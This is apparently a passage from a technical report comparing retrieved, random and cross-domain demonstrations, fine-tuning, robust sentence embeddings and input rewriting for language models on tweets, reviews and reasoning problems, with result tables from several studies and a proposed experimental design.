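Newer reasoning models are not necessarily better at ignoring unhelpful material. *Exposing the Cracks* tested translation with retrieved background information and found that reasoning models were even more easily misled by wrong information than ordinary ones, and tended to justify it. The models' confidence rose as their accuracy fell. Background information differs from labelled demonstrations, but a retriever that picks a misleading demonstration could plausibly cause the same kind of mistake.

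### Labelled news and unlabelled tweets

Long, Wang and Pan (2023), in *Adapt in Contexts*, tested what to do when the only labelled examples come from another domain. One of their tasks was to find names in tweets with the help of labelled news stories. They ignored the types of name because the datasets use different ones. ChatGPT and LLaMA-Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, received news sentences as demonstrations. These are the F1 scores on two collections of tweets, with fine-tuned models for comparison:

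| Model | What it received | WNUT 2016 | WNUT 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No demonstrations | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| ChatGPT | Random news | 39.7 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT | Retrieved news | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca | No demonstrations | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca | Random news | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-Alpaca | Retrieved news | 29.5 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Fine-tuning on news | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuning on news | 68.5 | 63.2 |
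| RoBERTa | Fine-tuning on news with retrieved tweets | 71.8 | 65.8 |

News demonstrations helped both prompted models, but ChatGPT did slightly better with random ones and LLaMA-Alpaca did clearly better with retrieved ones. ChatGPT also did better with random demonstrations on four collections of financial and biomedical text, and on all six changes of product category in a test of Amazon reviews. The margins were small, averaging less than a point on the reviews.

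Long and colleagues suggest that varied examples define the task better for a large model. This fits the slot-filling results, where ChatGPT also did better with random demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why LLaMA-Alpaca did better with similar ones. A weaker model may depend more on copying patterns from them. GPT-4o later did better with retrieved tweets on WNUT 2017, so ChatGPT in 2023 may also have been unusual, although those tweets came from the input's own domain. Posterior drift may also cause retrieval to fail across domains.

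The fine-tuned models were far ahead on tweets. RoBERTa, with only 561 million parameters, beat ChatGPT by more than 20 points after fine-tuning on news alone. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two versions of LLaMA, which have the same size and original training. Fine-tuning on news beat retrieved news demonstrations by 16 points on one collection and 27 on the other. The gap includes the benefit of using more data, because the fine-tuned version was trained on the whole news dataset, while the prompted one was given only five examples at a time.

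Current prompted models would narrow the gap with RoBERTa. GPT-4o scored 47.9 on WNUT 2017 without demonstrations, well above ChatGPT's 33.5, even though GPT-4o also had to give the type of each name.

On Amazon reviews, ChatGPT averaged 72.9% when given random reviews from another product category as demonstrations, better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa (65.7%) and a fine-tuned LLaMA (72.0%). As in the earlier comparisons, prompting was more competitive for judging sentiment than for labelling individual words.

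### What unlabelled posts can add

The last row of the table shows one way to use unlabelled posts from the target domain. For each labelled news sentence, Long and colleagues retrieved the five most similar tweets and placed them after it in the input. They then hid some of the words in the tweets and trained RoBERTa to label the names in the news sentence and, at the same time, to guess the hidden words. The guessing task needs no labels and exposes the model to the language of tweets.

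In this report's terms, this is fine-tuning with retrieved text, because it changes the model's weights and the tweets are unlabeled, so they cannot serve as demonstrations. Long and colleagues call it in-context learning.

Retrieved tweets added 3.3 points on WNUT 2016 and 2.6 on WNUT 2017 compared with ordinary fine-tuning on news. In two control experiments, random tweets added 0.8 and 1.5 points, and retrieved news sentences added less than half a point. Both the tweets and the search for similar ones therefore contributed to the gain.

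LLaMA gained less, a little over one point on each collection, and random tweets made it worse. Long and colleagues trained LLaMA only once per set-up, so small differences are uncertain. On reviews, unlabelled text from the target category raised RoBERTa's average accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5% and LLaMA's from 72.0% to 74.1%.

### Borrowing examples from other kinds of problem

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested newer models with demonstrations from other domains. They used six sets of logic and maths problems and took the demonstrations for each set from one of the others. This change of domain is larger than moving from news to tweets, because the problems themselves differ.

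They compared BM25, embedding search and a third method that takes the results of a search and reorders them by how informative they are to the model. The effect of the demonstrations depended strongly on the size of the model. In one case, three sizes of Gemma 3 had to work out the order of a set of objects from clues, and the demonstrations came from ProofWriter, which asks whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules:

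| Model | No demonstrations | BM25 | Embedding search | Reordered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.7% | 41.3% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.0% | 67.0% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.7% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 87.7% |

The 27-billion-parameter model gained 12.3 points from embedding search, while the smallest gained almost nothing. With BM25, the smallest model lost 19 points, perhaps because examples that share words with a problem don't always require the same reasoning. That loss was one of the largest effects in the study. On grade-school maths problems, by comparison, demonstrations from another domain never changed the largest model's accuracy by more than about half a point.

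Liu and colleagues looked at problems that the largest model solved only with demonstrations. They conclude that the useful examples supplied a pattern of reasoning, such as a missing link in a chain of deductions. Another language model classified these patterns, so the conclusion depends on the accuracy of that classification.

The main results compare retrieved demonstrations with none, so they don't show whether random examples from the same sources would have worked as well. This matters because random selection did better for ChatGPT. The results show that examples from a different domain can help a large model a great deal when the underlying task is similar. All the problems are in edited English, so the results don't show whether retrieved demonstrations help with typos or slang.

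### When noise misleads the search

Misspellings can disrupt the search for demonstrations. If someone types "enocre" in the BM25 example above, a search for whole words loses the 6.9 points from its most useful match and ranks the posts by common words such as "was". Luo and colleagues split words into pieces before searching, which allows partial matches but also lets a fragment match an unrelated word.

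Embedding search has a similar weakness. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, tested LASER, a program that turns sentences into vectors. They damaged about 1,000 English sentences and had LASER find the original of each one. The candidates included decoys in which a small change, such as a different name or number, had altered the meaning. The table shows how often the search picked the wrong sentence, for LASER and for a retrained version called RoLASER:

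| Change to the sentence | LASER | RoLASER |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions ("I'm" for "I am") | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Slang words | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Homophones ("there" for "their") | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| One set of social media abbreviations | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| Keyboard typos | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| Added or missing spaces | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| Digits for letters ("loV3") | 68.6% | 3.0% |

The changes that did most damage alter characters and so break words into unusual tokens. Replacing whole words with slang had much less effect.

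To train RoLASER, Nishimwe and colleagues took two million clean sentences and added noise to most of them. The original LASER turned each clean sentence into a vector, and RoLASER learned to produce the same vector from the noisy version. A variant of RoLASER that reads characters made fewer errors than LASER on typos, spaces and digits, but more on every other kind of noise.

Real posts were easier to match than these artificial ones. When matching Reddit posts with their hand-standardised versions, LASER picked the wrong sentence 4.1% of the time and RoLASER 2.3%. On tweets, both models made almost no errors. But these tests had no decoys, so the candidates were easier to tell apart.

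Finding the exact original is also a stricter test than finding a useful demonstration. If a typo slightly shifts the embedding of "the encore was unreal", the search may still return praise for another concert, which would work just as well. LASER is small by current standards, with 45 million parameters, and newer retrievers may handle noise better. The 2024 results therefore show which kinds of noise can disrupt a search, but not how many labels that disruption makes wrong.

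Some errors would remain even with a robust retriever. Nishimwe and colleagues point out that "smh" can mean "shaking my head" or "so much hate". Only the surrounding conversation could show which meaning to search for, and their method treats each sentence separately.

### Rewriting the input instead

An alternative to retrieving similar examples is to rewrite the input in the style of the examples, which goes further than correcting its typos. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) showed Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 16 unlabelled texts from the familiar domain and had it rewrite the input as if it were one of them. They produced four rewrites this way, classified these and the original, and combined the five answers.

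They tested the method on a fine-tuned BERT and on Falcon, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model with 16 demonstrations. They also tried simple paraphrasing, without examples of the familiar style. These are the accuracy scores on unfamiliar text:

| Task | BERT | BERT, paraphrased | BERT, rewritten | Falcon | Falcon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
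| Toxic comments | 53.9% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Topics of news rewritten as tweets | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 25.9% | 27.8% |

Rewriting helped BERT on all three tasks and made Falcon worse on two. Falcon's improvement on the third means little, because it was barely better than guessing among the four topics. A fine-tuned T5 also benefited, though less than BERT on sentiment and toxic comments. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely to help people who already use a large language model for classification.

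Moving the text towards the familiar domain explains only part of BERT's gain. Plain paraphrasing produced more than half of the improvement on sentiment and worked better than rewriting on toxic comments. Some of the benefit probably came from clearer wording and from combining five answers.

The method also takes a lot of computation, as it needs four generated texts for every post. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this by rewriting only the posts that BERT classified with low confidence. On sentiment, they rewrote 57% of the posts, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Asking the rewriting model for the label can also be simpler. On toxic comments, Stable Beluga 2 scored 71.8% when prompted directly, well above BERT with either kind of rewriting.

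The news test is a rare comparison of writing styles with the content held roughly constant. O'Brien and colleagues made a second version of each news article in the style of a social media post. BERT, fine-tuned on the original style, fell from 94.4% to 88.6%. Stable Beluga 2, prompted with examples in the original style, fell only from 81.4% to 80.5%. BERT lost more than six times as much but was still eight points ahead. Rewriting recovered about a fifth of BERT's loss. The posts were artificial, so they may have contained fewer misspellings and less slang than real ones.

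### An experiment nobody in these studies ran

Each of these studies varies only some of the relevant factors. Dong and colleagues come closest to a full test, because they varied the noise in the requests, the noise in the collection and the selection method. But they had only 30 requests per condition, and their fine-tuned models were much smaller than ChatGPT. Long and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on models of equal size but did not vary the spelling. O'Brien and colleagues varied the style but did not retrieve labelled demonstrations.

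The tests proposed earlier, which compare original posts with their standardised versions, could also cover retrieval. For each version of the input, researchers could draw demonstrations from the original or standardised version of a separate collection, choosing them at random or by retrieval, which gives eight conditions for the prompted model. Fine-tuning the same model on each version of the collection and testing it on both kinds of input would add four more. All twelve could be repeated with a collection from another community.

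An extra condition could separate the harm noise does to the search from the harm it does to the language model's use of the examples. The retriever would search with the standardised version of a post, while the language model would still receive the original. Suppose retrieval beats random selection by six points on standardised posts but only two on the originals. If searching with the standardised version raises the two-point gain to five, the search accounts for three of the four missing points, and a better retriever could recover them. If the gain stays at two, the search was already working well enough, and the problem is in how the language model uses the examples.
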